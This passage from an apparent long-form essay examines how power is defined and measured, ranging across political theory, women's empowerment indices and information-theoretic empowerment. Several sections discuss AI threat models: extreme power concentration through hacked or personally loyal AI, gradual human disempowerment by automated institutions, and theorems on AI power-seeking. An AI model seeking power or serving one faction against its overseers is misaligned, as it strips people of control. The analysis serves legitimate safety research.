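A single number is more useful when we don't know who will deal with whom, or about what. If an AI system is collecting money and passwords, its overseers have reason to worry before they know how it will use them. A single number also suits resources that are easy to exchange, such as money, better than those that are hard to convert, such as an aircraft carrier. Over long periods, even states can convert much of what they have. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and economic strength have often influenced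 the balance of power more than specific weapons have.

### Counting chips

Research on whether AI could concentrate too much power in a few hands faces the same choice. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs broaden Weber's definition of power to include securing outcomes that nobody resists. They call concentration of power extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

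This definition is relational, but the figures Stead and Hobbs give are shares of resources. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs also consider who has access to the most advanced models and who captures the economic benefits.

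Baldwin's objection applies to these figures too. A company that dominates the chip market can make AI developers pay more or wait longer, but it can't use its market share to make a court rule in its favour. The firms are also at different stages of one supply chain. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs, and the three cloud companies buy many of them, so each firm's power is limited by its need for the others. Control can also change hands while the shares stay the same, because, as Stead and Hobbs warn, someone could hack AI systems or make them loyal to a particular person.

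Soldiers also complicate a resource index. CINC counts them as part of a state's power, but a ruler depends on them too, because they can refuse orders or stage a coup. Stead and Hobbs fear that AI could free leaders from depending on soldiers and officials. If a ruler replaced half the army with obedient machines, the country's share of military personnel would fall even though the ruler would have more power over its people.

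The best defence of counting resources is that we can do it in advance. Regulators can find out who owns the chips this year, but the outcome of a struggle for control might come too late to be useful, especially if the winner's position can't be reversed. Stead and Hobbs treat unequal access to hardware as one route to acquiring power, and would still ask whether those with the hardware could disempower most people and keep them disempowered.

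Carroll and Kenkel's work suggests that resource data can also support relational predictions, but their algorithms learned from a long record of disputes. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between AI companies, governments and the public. Researchers could still report who relies on each supplier and how long switching to another would take. They can find out both in advance, just as they can count chips.

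## Can there be power that no agent holds?

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the American philosopher Iris Marion Young describes a single mother called Sandy, whose landlord sells her building to a developer. Sandy looks for a flat closer to her job in a suburban shopping centre. The ones she can afford are far from any useful bus route, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a small flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she can no longer pay. She and her two children face homelessness.

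Everyone Sandy deals with obeys the law and treats her decently. Young concluded that Sandy suffers an injustice that no particular person committed, because it results from many people pursuing ordinary aims under accepted rules. Theorists disagree about whether Sandy's situation is also a case of power.

### Boundaries on what anyone can do

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks power can exist without an agent who holds it. In *De-Facing Power* (2000), she described power as a set of boundaries, such as laws, norms and institutions, that limit what anyone can do, including people who seem powerful. At one of the two Connecticut schools she studied, in a poor area, teachers imposed strict discipline partly because they thought obedience would keep the children safe in a dangerous neighbourhood that the teachers couldn't change. Pupils at the other school, in a rich suburb, had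 more say in the classroom, but they too had to meet standards of achievement that hardly anyone there questioned.

Hayward debated the issue with Lukes in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), using American housing as the main example. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new homes. Less than 2% of these mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency favoured segregated neighbourhoods. Its officials clearly had power, but their policy also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods as they were. Decades after the agency stopped discriminating, suburbs still restricted the building of flats and spent their taxes only on their own residents.

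Hayward considers these limits a form of power because they are social in origin, unequal, and open to change. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she judges power relations by how much the people affected can help reshape them.

### Could anyone have acted otherwise?

Lukes replied that only agents have power, and only when they could have acted otherwise. He counted inaction too, as with U.S. Steel's silence in Gary. A council that could allow flats but never thinks of doing so therefore has power over people who need them. But if a housing shortage results from thousands of separate moves that nobody could have coordinated, Lukes would attribute it to structure rather than power.

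He worried that people with power would otherwise escape responsibility by blaming "the system". When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials hesitated to send combat troops without the state governor's consent, citing the Constitution, though one admitted that they could physically have done it. A sheriff in Michigan ignored his own governor's plea to wait for a formal request and sent help. A formal model that listed only lawful actions might give the officials a single option, and therefore no power, whereas a model that also listed unlawful actions would give them some.

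Hayward feared the opposite excuse, that if nobody is to blame, nobody has to do anything. She wouldn't blame a family for moving to the suburbs, but she would give it a share of political responsibility for changing the rules, an idea she took from Young. Lukes also accepted the idea of political responsibility, and both would investigate the zoning laws. Their remaining disagreement is partly about which word to use.

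Lazar prefers Lukes's usage for a practical reason. Other concepts, such as unfair distribution, can describe how structures affect people's prospects, but he thinks only "power over" describes the relation between one agent and another.

### Systematic luck

Dowding also thinks that only agents have power. He calls it the "blame fallacy" to infer from some people's powerlessness that powerful people must be holding them back. He adds that some people are systematically lucky, meaning their place in society gets them what they want without their having to act. His example is capitalists, who benefit because governments facing elections avoid policies that would frighten investors. If capitalists are merely lucky, they can't respond when someone challenges their interests.

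In *Power and luck*, Lukes and LaDawn Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians simply by deciding where to invest. They also point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, so the capitalists' advantage depends on political choices.

By Nagel's definition, someone has power over an outcome when their preferences cause it. Suppose the government would raise taxes if investors stopped minding high taxes. Then the investors' preferences are keeping taxes low, so the investors have power even if they never lobby anyone. If the government would keep taxes low whatever investors wanted, they get low taxes only by luck.

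### A loss that nobody caused alone

Suppose Rooms 2, 3 and 4 stay open only while at least 50 of B's 100 neighbours pay for their upkeep. All 100 move to a cheaper building, but B can't afford to move and is left with only Room 1. B's channel-capacity empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0, as it would if A had locked the doors.

The measure records B's loss correctly, but it doesn't identify anyone who had power over B. Dahl's measure gives each neighbour 0, as it did for A and D when both locked the doors, because the rooms would have closed even if one neighbour had stayed. Dividing the loss equally would assign each neighbour 0.02 bits, but it wouldn't show that any of them controlled the rooms.

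Any 50 neighbours could have kept the rooms open by agreeing to stay. Lukes would therefore ask whether they could realistically have made that agreement, and whether anybody could have changed the rule that only residents pay. Hayward would call the rule itself part of the power that confines B. The formula gives the same 2-bit loss whether Lukes or Hayward is right.

### Discipline and the making of subjects

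Barnett and Duvall's idea of productive power draws on the work of the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who thought that power also shapes the people it acts on. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he described how armies, schools, hospitals and prisons trained people with timetables, drills and examinations. Drill made soldiers both more capable and more obedient. Experts also compared people with a norm and sorted them into types, such as the "delinquent", whose whole life and character they then studied.

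Foucault's best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Guards in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see the guards. Suppose a prisoner, B, would gain 1 by slipping out to a better room but lose 20 if seen by a guard. B will stay in the cell if the chance of being watched is above 1 in 20, so the tower can be empty on most days.

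As long as B can't find out whether a guard is in the tower today or what the guard wants, neither affects what B does. The guard therefore has no power over B by Dahl's test or Nagel's. Foucault stressed that almost anyone could operate the tower. Lukes could answer that whoever built it, or could order it closed, does have power.

Foucault later argued that power works only on people who are able to act differently. He considered a slave in chains to be under physical constraint, not in a relation of power. The formal measures nearly reverse this. B's scores fall when A locks the doors, but years of training that kept B in Room 1 would leave B's channel-capacity empowerment unchanged, just as A's persuasion did. A recruit's score may even rise during training, because he learns to do more.

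His account of categories is harder to fit into a formal model. Suppose doctors class B as "frail", and the caretaker stops letting B go upstairs to Rooms 3 and 4. A modeller who takes the label for granted will miss B's loss, as with the room that A left off the list. A model that includes the doctors' decision will show B's channel-capacity empowerment falling from 2 bits to 1. But the modeller must first suspect that people made the label and could have made it differently.

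A new category can also create new goals. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault argued that nineteenth-century doctors turned homosexuality from a set of forbidden acts into a kind of person. People in that category later used it to demand acceptance. The classification had made them both easier to control and better able to organise. A model with a fixed list of agents and goals would leave out this change.

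### Expectations and social scripts

Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, try to connect ideas like Foucault's to mathematics. They use active inference, a theory in which living things act and learn so as to reduce the gap between what they expect and what they sense. The theory measures this gap with a quantity called variational free energy:

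F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world and o is what the person observes. The first term measures how far the person's current beliefs, q(s), have moved from their earlier beliefs, p(s). The second measures how well the current beliefs explain the observation. People can reduce F by changing their beliefs or by acting so that the world matches what they expect.

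Albarracin and colleagues argue that social power depends partly on attracting the attention of people who can help, and partly on being able to process information. They are most interested in "scripts", shared stories about how people behave. For example, suppose a script leads B to expect to be in Room 1 with probability 0.97 and in each other room with probability 0.01. Being in Room 1 then gives B only 0.04 bits of surprise, compared with 6.6 bits for any other room. If these expectations also guide B's actions, B will tend to stay in Room 1 even with the doors open.

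But the formula for F doesn't show whether B learned the script from experience or from A. Albarracin and colleagues also measure an agent's potential influence by the mutual information between its actions and the state of the world, so the modeller must already have picked out an agent. They leave some variables out of the mathematics because they consider them impractical to model, including the family and place a person is born into and the circumstances that limit what that person can do with other people's attention. Young and Hayward would consider these among the most important parts of Sandy's situation.

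### Who is the agent?

Hayward and Lukes end their exchange with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot a tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver replies that the bank would send someone else, and that the bank has orders from the East to make the land pay or close. He says there may be nobody to shoot.

If he is right, he has 0 bits of channel-capacity empowerment over whether the house survives, even though he can refuse the job. If all the available drivers could agree to refuse, they would have 1 bit together. The bank also has 1 bit if we treat its order as a free choice, but 0 if refusing would only get it replaced by another bank that gave the same order. The result depends on whom the modeller treats as an agent and which actions the modeller considers possible for that agent.

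In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to find agents in a causal model. They defined agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which would exclude a boulder sliding across ice. One of their examples is a mouse that can go left or right across ice to get cheese. Their diagram has one layer for events, such as the mouse's move and where it ends up, and another for the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses. The mouse's move counts as a decision if moving the cheese changes how the mouse chooses.

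The tractor driver passes the test for being an agent if he would stop knocking down houses once it no longer earned him a wage, but being an agent doesn't give him any power over the house. The bank also passes if the model includes a variable for its orders. A housing market might pass too, because the flow of buyers changes when prices do, but this happens only because individual buyers react. The test therefore can't settle whether to attribute power to the market or to the people in it.

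*On Agency* likens attributions of agency to Foucault's classifications, and gives the example of a mechanic who calls one part the "cause" of a motor's fault. She knows that the part has no will, but she uses the label to decide where to work. Similarly, a regulator might treat a company as the agent because the regulator can fine it, whatever its employees could have done.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

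The driver's excuse is that someone else would do his job. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers whole systems in which this is true of most participants. He calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it doesn't depend much on which agents carry out which parts. His examples include wars and economies.

In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they need nothing from outside their network. Competition pushes each company to keep producing, and the result is a disaster that no single human or machine caused. One commenter asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would use its resources in ways that harmed them. Critch's story is most plausible if a company that spends money on protecting people loses business to one that doesn't. Each company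 might then have almost no power over the outcome, like each of B's neighbours, although a binding agreement among all of them could prevent the disaster.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them to work, pay taxes, fight, and create and pass on ideas. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Losses in one area could then speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers persuade governments to weaken workers' rights.

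Emerson's equation describes this mechanism well, since people lose power over institutions that no longer depend on them. Suppose a government gives in to a policy demand with probability 0.9 if there is a general strike and 0.1 otherwise. Workers who can organise a strike then have about 0.53 bits of channel-capacity empowerment over the policy. If AI does their work and the probability becomes 0.1 either way, they have 0 bits, even though they still have the right to strike. This loss can happen without anyone planning it.

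*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this power would probably pass to other people. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital, and they could tax or own whatever AI systems earned. The essay accepts that most people might lose out, but argues that the few who run the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to let themselves lose control unless their AI systems are working against them. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people want, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want.

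This objection brings back Lukes's question of who could have acted otherwise. If a few dozen people could stop the process by agreeing to do so, Lukes would say they have power, even if they never use it. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that such agreements might still be impossible to reach. For example, states in an arms race might each have a loyal AI diplomat whose threats and commitments are so complicated that they prevent a settlement. The author was uncertain, and thought the outcome depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

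*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government may organise, protest or change the law long before the process is complete. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which people's expectations change the outcome. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval.

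If people start with full influence over an institution and lose a tenth of what remains each year, they have about 12% left after 20 years. If they also regain 5% of the influence they are missing each year, their influence levels off at a third. But if regaining influence takes influence, so that the 5% rate shrinks in proportion to what they have left, their influence keeps falling towards zero.

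## Does empowerment mean the same thing in development work, psychology and AI?

Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" for people's loss of influence over society, while Klyubin and colleagues use "empowerment" for a quantity measured in bits. The much older verb "empower" originally meant to authorise someone, as when a client empowers a lawyer to sign a contract. Around 1980, psychologists and development workers began to use the word for something people do for themselves.

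In community psychology, Rappaport (1987) described empowerment as a process by which people, organisations and communities "gain mastery over their affairs". He expected it to look different from person to person. A tenant who learns to read a lease and a patients' group that wins seats on a hospital's board could both be examples. Zimmerman (1995) argued that individual empowerment involves believing you can influence events, understanding how to do it, and acting. He doubted that researchers should try to build a universal scale for it. In AI, by contrast, Klyubin and colleagues (2005) presented empowerment as "A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control", the subtitle of their paper.

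Psychologists who study workplaces usually treat empowerment as a state of mind. In 1995 the management researcher Gretchen Spreitzer tested a questionnaire for it in *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace*. Employees rate how much their work means to them, how competent they feel, how much choice they have in how they work (self-determination), and how much they affect what happens at work (impact). The impact score measures what employees believe, so an employee whose manager throws away every suggestion unread could still score highly, though her suggestions carry 0 bits of information to the company's decisions.

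A later test of the questionnaire, *Psychological empowerment as a multidimensional construct*, found that self-determination is a precursor of impact. It found the same a year later, after the employer had redesigned people's jobs. People may need some choice in their work before they feel that they affect anything.

### Choices that people once lacked

The economist Kabeer (1999), in *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, defined women's empowerment as the process by which people gain the ability to make strategic life choices that others had denied them, such as whether to marry, where to live and how to earn a living. This ability has three parts: resources, such as land, schooling and relatives who will help; agency, the ability to set goals and act on them; and achievements, the results. Kabeer (2005), in *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, equated disempowerment with the denial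 of choice, so a landowner who has always chosen freely is powerful but has not been empowered.

Jo Rowlands, who studied women's groups in Honduras in the 1990s, distinguished "power over" and "power to" from "power with", which is acting together, and "power within", which is self-respect and an awareness of one's rights. Channel-capacity empowerment is closest to "power to". It can also represent "power with" if the modeller treats a group as the agent, but it has no counterpart to "power within".

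### Nine indicators out of twelve

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index turns these ideas into a household survey. The US Agency for International Development, the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) and a research group at Oxford launched it in 2012. *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013) describes the original version, which covers five domains: decisions about farming, productive resources, income, leadership in the community, and time. By IFPRI's count, at least 247 organisations in 59 countries have used some version of the index.

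Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, adapted the index so that development projects could measure their own effects. Their version has 12 indicators, each with a threshold, grouped into three domains that match Rowlands's power within, power to and power with.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of a threshold |
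|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic agency (power within) | Autonomy over income, self-efficacy, attitudes to violence by husbands, respect in the household | Thinks a husband may not hit his wife in any of five situations |
| Instrumental agency (power to) | Farming decisions, assets, control of income, financial services, workload, visits to important places | Works less than 10.5 hours a day, counting half the time spent minding children during other activities |
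| Collective agency (power with) | Membership of a group, membership of an influential group | Is active in at least one group |

A person counts as empowered if they reach at least nine of the 12 thresholds. In surveys of about 11,500 women for projects in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso and Mali, 16% of women and 43% of men did so. The remaining women reached 49% of the thresholds on average. To calculate the women's score, we count each empowered woman as 1 and every other woman as the share of thresholds she reaches:

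0.16 + 0.84 × 0.49 = 0.57

Meeting a ninth threshold therefore adds 4/12 to a woman's score, four times as much as any earlier one, and meeting a tenth adds nothing. The overall index gives this score a weight of 90% and gives the other 10% to a parity score, which compares each woman with the man in her household. In 70% of households the woman fell short of parity, by 33% on average, so the parity score was 1 − 0.70 × 0.33 = 0.77 and the overall index was 0.59.

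A woman can reach the threshold for farming decisions without making any alone. Joint decisions count, partly because women in Ghana said they wanted more say but not sole responsibility, in case something went wrong. She can also reach it if she feels she could take part in a decision but chooses not to. Channel-capacity empowerment also counts options that a person never uses, but it depends on what she could do, not what she thinks she could do.

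Malapit and colleagues left "power over" out of their index because the people they interviewed disliked coercion. Rowlands had also warned that men would feel threatened if women could gain power only at their expense. But leaving it out doesn't remove the conflict, since a husband who used to decide alone loses some control when he has to decide jointly. Quisumbing, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing agency and empowerment in agricultural development projects*, describe a woman in Nepal whose fellow group members came to her home and humiliated her husband for beating her, which ended the violence. The women used "power with" one another to gain "power over" him. The index would record that she belonged to the group, but not that the group confronted her husband.

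### More confidence without more say

*Impact of a homestead food production program on women's empowerment* (Waid, Wendt and colleagues, 2022) used the 12 indicators in a randomised trial in north-eastern Bangladesh. From 2015 to 2018, Helen Keller International formed groups of about 16 women in half of the trial's 96 settlements. The charity taught the women to grow vegetables and raise poultry, visited their homes, and gave them seeds and tools. Interviewers surveyed 457 women and 428 men a few months after the programme ended.

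The clearest difference in women's sense of control was in self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can do what they set out to do. In the programme's settlements, 55% of women reached the threshold for self-efficacy, compared with 32% elsewhere. But Waid and colleagues found no effect on women's input into farming decisions or on their visits to important places, so women felt more capable without having more control on either of these measures.

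Other measures of control did improve. More women in the programme owned enough assets to reach the threshold (85% against 75%), probably because they still had the tools the programme gave them. The evidence that they had more control over income was weaker. Quisumbing and colleagues also found an effect on farming decisions when they counted how many kinds of decision each woman took part in instead of using the threshold. More households in the programme grew vegetables and kept poultry, so women may have had more to decide without having more say in each decision.

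All the answers were self-reported, and nobody observed how couples made decisions. Men's self-efficacy was also higher in the programme's settlements, at 52% compared with 35%, so the women's confidence may not reflect a change in their position relative to their husbands.

The opposite can also happen. In a savings-group project in Burkina Faso, women took part in more kinds of decisions about farming, credit and income, but they found violence by husbands acceptable in more situations. Quisumbing and colleagues examined 32 comparisons across 11 projects in South Asia and Africa. Women's overall scores rose in 12 and fell in two. The survey measures of intrinsic agency changed least, yet many women said in interviews that the projects had made them more confident. The survey questions may not have captured this change, or the women may have overstated it out of politeness because the projects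 had helped them.

Researchers have begun to report felt and actual control separately. IFPRI describes survey tools, tested in 18 countries, that treat control over assets, decision-making and sense of control as different dimensions. *Applying the Women's Empowerment Metric in National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, by Myers, Heckert and colleagues, describes a shorter index for national surveys that takes 15 minutes and has 12 indicators. The index drops self-efficacy and adds resources such as phones and secure property rights. IFPRI and its partners presented the latest version in March 2025, when nobody had yet used it to evaluate a project.

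### Four differences from channel-capacity empowerment

| | Process or state? | Does a sense of control count? | Must the person have been without choice before? | Can someone else give it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabeer's definition | Process | Yes, as part of agency | Yes | Others can provide resources, but not agency |
| Spreitzer's questionnaire | State | Nothing else does | No | Managers can only encourage it |
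| Malapit and colleagues' index | State | Yes, in some indicators | No | In part, for example by giving assets |
| Channel-capacity empowerment | State | No | No | Yes |

The agriculture index, like the AI measure, measures a person's situation at one moment. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) adopts Kabeer's definition of empowerment as "a process of change", but the index classes a person as empowered or disempowered by their score at the time of the survey. Many of the 43% of men who count as empowered may never have lacked the choices in question. Similarly, in the four-room example, someone whose doors have always been open and someone whose doors A unlocked this morning both have 2 bits.

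We could measure the process by subtracting the earlier score from the later one, which gives 0 bits for A and 2 bits for B. The difference wouldn't show whether anyone had denied B a choice, because B would gain the same 2 bits if builders had only just finished the other three rooms. It also wouldn't distinguish strategic choices from trivial ones.

A can give B 2 bits of empowerment by unlocking the doors while B is asleep. Development researchers are more doubtful that one person can give another power, and Quisumbing and colleagues note that projects may only give women opportunities to empower themselves. In 1987 the American researchers Judith Gruber and Edison Trickett described a related paradox at a public high school that had tried to share power with parents and students through a governing council. The position that let the teachers offer others a say also left them with most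 of the influence. B is in a similar position to those parents and students if A unlocks the doors but keeps the keys.

### A hundred new commands

Suppose B uses an AI assistant with four commands, each of which reliably produces a different result. An update adds 100 more such commands, but B never hears about it. B's channel-capacity empowerment still rises from 2 bits to log₂ 104, or about 6.7 bits. If there is one goal for each result and no discount for delay, B's goal-attainment power stays at 2 bits, because B doesn't know how to attain the new goals.

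A friend then teaches B ten of the new commands. Rappaport would probably say that B gains some mastery at this point. Goal-attainment power rises to log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, but channel-capacity empowerment stays at 6.7 bits because the commands were already available.

If the new commands work only in a language B can't write, B can't use them, and both measures should stay at 2 bits. But a modeller who takes the list of actions from the assistant's manual will still get 6.7 bits for channel-capacity empowerment. The agriculture survey reduces the risk of counting options people can't use by asking whether a household that didn't borrow could have done so if it had wanted to, rather than whether there is a bank nearby.

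A smaller count can even be a good sign. In another project in Burkina Faso, women who raised poultry said they no longer needed to borrow money to buy meat for visitors, because they could kill one of their own chickens. They might report fewer sources of credit, even though they had gained a better choice.

### Has the word lost its politics?

In the 1980s, feminist activists in South Asia used "empowerment" to describe collective struggles against male authority, caste and landlords. Srilatha Batliwala, an Indian activist who helped spread the term, argued in *Taking the Power out of Empowerment* (2007) that governments and aid agencies had since reduced it to small loans and other help for individual women. In 1999, Kabeer had described a wide gap between empowerment as a process and advocacy that requires numbers. In a talk reported by BroadAgenda, she said better living standards are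 good but "not necessarily about challenging power".

The agencies could reply that a woman with land and savings is better able to challenge anyone, and that governments rarely pay for what they can't measure. Quisumbing and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They distinguish between projects that reach women, projects that benefit them and projects that empower them, and say that many projects claiming to empower women have plans only to reach and benefit them.

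Critics could accuse AI researchers of going further, since their formula leaves out whether people were previously denied power, how they struggled for it and who controls access to it. But there is a good case that the technical term is only a homonym, like "work" in physics. The theorems about the quantity would hold under any other name. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a score that would apply to a bacterium as well as a person, and they made no claim about liberation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write "information-theoretic empowerment" to keep the meanings apart.

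The defence that "empowerment" is only a homonym is weaker when researchers apply the measure to people. A paper about an assistant that "disempowers" a bystander, or an AI objective that "preserves human empowerment", interests readers partly because they care about empowerment in the ordinary sense. The formula may then repeat what Batliwala objected to by replacing a change in who controls whom with options for individuals. But it need not do so. Yang and colleagues used a similar measure to reveal harm to someone the assistant's designers had ignored, and Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with less power.

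We can test a claim about empowerment by replacing the word with "channel capacity". "Agents that maximise their channel capacity can learn to balance a pole" is as informative as before, but "Our assistant raised workers' channel capacity" is no longer obviously good news. A company that makes the second claim because its assistant now has 104 commands would still have to show that workers know about the commands, can use them, and have more say over their work as a result.

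## Can there be one correct formula for power?

Development workers and AI researchers can use "empowerment" to mean different things without contradicting each other. But political theorists who disagree about power usually think they are disagreeing about the same thing. Their dispute may have lasted so long because no definition could settle it.

### Essentially contested concepts

In the mid-1950s, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will always dispute the proper use of some concepts, and that each side can support its view with good reasons. He called these concepts essentially contested. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He gave seven conditions:

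- The concept is evaluative, because it credits someone with an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can describe it differently by giving more weight to different parts.
- Its meaning can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends that use against theirs.
- All sides trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept.
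- Their competition helps to sustain or develop what that example achieved.

Power wasn't among Gallie's examples, as Parietti (2015) points out in *On the Concept of Power*, and it fits some of the conditions badly. We don't credit a dictator's power to him as an achievement, and theorists of power share no original example. Lukes and the American political theorist William Connolly nevertheless argued in 1974 that power is essentially contested. Connolly thought that when we say A has power over B, we partly hold A responsible for the limits on what B can do, and expect A to justify them. People who disagree about responsibility will therefore disagree about who has power. This would explain why Hayward and Lukes argued over the word "power" even though both wanted to investigate the zoning laws.

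Morriss replied that we need to know what people can do before we can decide what they are responsible for. A passer-by who can swim has the power to save a drowning child, whether or not we would blame him for walking on. He thought we use the concept of power to find out what people can do, to assign responsibility, and to judge societies by how much power they give their members. Much of the confusion about power comes from mixing up these purposes.

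Dowding thinks that careful definition settles most of the dispute. He separates "outcome power", the ability to bring about outcomes, from "social power", the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. Once we know which one someone means, we can usually investigate who has it.

The sociologist Mark Haugaard doubts that power is a single concept. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who noted that board games, card games and ball games have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, but no one feature in common. If power is a family of concepts, we can choose whichever one suits our question without showing that the others are wrong.

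### Power as possibility

Parietti thinks this debate has missed the basic question. Dahl defined power by what A can get B to do. But "can" means "has the power to", so the definition uses the idea it should explain. Replacing "power" with "ability" or "capacity" doesn't help, because we would have to explain those words with "can" too.

Parietti concludes that power is possibility, as opposed to necessity, and that it is a category we need in order to think about action at all rather than something we can observe. He thinks nuclear power, the balance of power and the separation of powers have possibility in common, a direct answer to Haugaard.

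The formal measures support Parietti in one respect. A modeller lists the actions open to B before calculating anything, so the formulas measure how much B can do without explaining what "can" means. Parietti's own account doesn't provide a number, and he doesn't intend it to, since he thinks a correct concept of power only helps us avoid errors.

Parietti also argues that if people obeyed only because of rewards and threats, the same necessity would bind the bosses, those who carry out their orders and their victims, so this would not be power. Most people would say that a tyrant who ruled this way had a great deal of power, which counts against a definition that he hopes will capture the word's common meaning.

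### What the measures agree on

Even without an agreed definition, we can ask when different formulas must give the same ranking. Oberman, whose model of advice replaced A's keys with influence, answers this with an account in two layers. The basic layer compares the futures that people can bring about. If F(x) is the set of futures open to someone in situation x, then

x gives at least as much power as y if F(x) ⊇ F(y)

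In words, someone in x can bring about everything that someone in y can, and perhaps more. Equivalently, for every possible goal, someone in x could do at least as well as someone in y.

This inclusion order leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman's example of such a pair is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. We need his other layer to rank every pair. It assigns a number to each set of futures, which requires a further choice, such as what probability to give each goal.

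The table compares three sets of options, assuming that people are certain to get whichever option they choose. In the third row, each option's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as before. In the last row, c may be worth up to 10.

| Measure | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | {c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option count | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Channel-capacity empowerment | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, all options worth up to 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
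| POWER, c worth up to 10 | 0.67 | 5.03 | 5 |

The set {a, b, c} includes both of the others and scores highest in every row. But {a, b} and {c} share no options, so their ranking depends on the measure. Option count ranks {a, b} above {c}. If c may be worth up to 10, POWER ranks {c} above {a, b}, although someone who has only c has no choice.

Some measures don't respect inclusion. As we saw, goal-attainment power can fall when a person who makes mistakes gets more options. The obvious way to remove luck from POWER, subtracting what B would get by choosing at random, has the same problem. Suppose B can enter a room worth 10 or a cellar worth 0. B gets 10 by choosing well and 5 on average by choosing at random, so the difference is 5. If a second room worth 10 opens, B gets 6.67 on average by choosing at random, and the difference falls to 3.33. So the inclusion order also depends on a judgement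 that extra options never reduce anyone's power.

### Four requirements

Oberman narrows the choice with four requirements for measuring power between a person and an adviser:

- The measure doesn't depend on a distribution of possible goals.
- It reflects how far someone can change outcomes, not how good the outcomes already are.
- It is zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and it equals the power of an agent acting directly if the person always obeys.
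- It lets us subtract to find how much the person has lost.

Oberman thinks POWER fails the first two of the four criteria. Channel-capacity empowerment meets both but fails the last, because it ignores what people value. The inclusion order leaves some pairs unranked, so it can't give a single figure for the loss. Oberman doesn't say that Heitzig and Potham's measures fail any of the criteria. He notes that they want an AI system to maximise human power, while he studies how an adviser with another objective might reduce it.

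Oberman uses two formulas to meet his own requirements. The person's power is their guaranteed value, and the adviser's power is how far it could move events away from what would have happened without it. This distance is roughly the largest change the adviser could make to the probability of any event. An adviser that could raise B's chance of buying ugly wallpaper by five percentage points would score the same as one that could raise B's chance of dying by five points. Oberman acknowledges this drawback. He also accepts that his measure counts the ability to wreck someone's plans as much as the ability to help, which he thinks is right for measuring a threat.

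Guaranteed value also has a drawback. We can calculate it for every possible goal, but to get a single number, Oberman uses the goals the person had at the start. If B wanted only Room 1 all along, A can lock the other three doors and this number won't change. It misses B's loss of control because B happens to want the unlocked room, which is the same fault Oberman found in POWER. The full list of guarantees, one for each possible goal, does show the loss, because B can no longer secure any other room, but it doesn't give us a single number.

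### How much the distribution of goals decides

Oberman's first requirement responds to a dispute about the theorems of Turner and colleagues. To show that agents with most goals would seek POWER, Turner and colleagues swap the values of the possible states and count how often each situation is better. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this count is little evidence of what any actual agent will do.

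Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. But this doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, because he didn't get his values by assigning them at random. He thinks the same could be true of an AI system that learns its values from reasonably good training.

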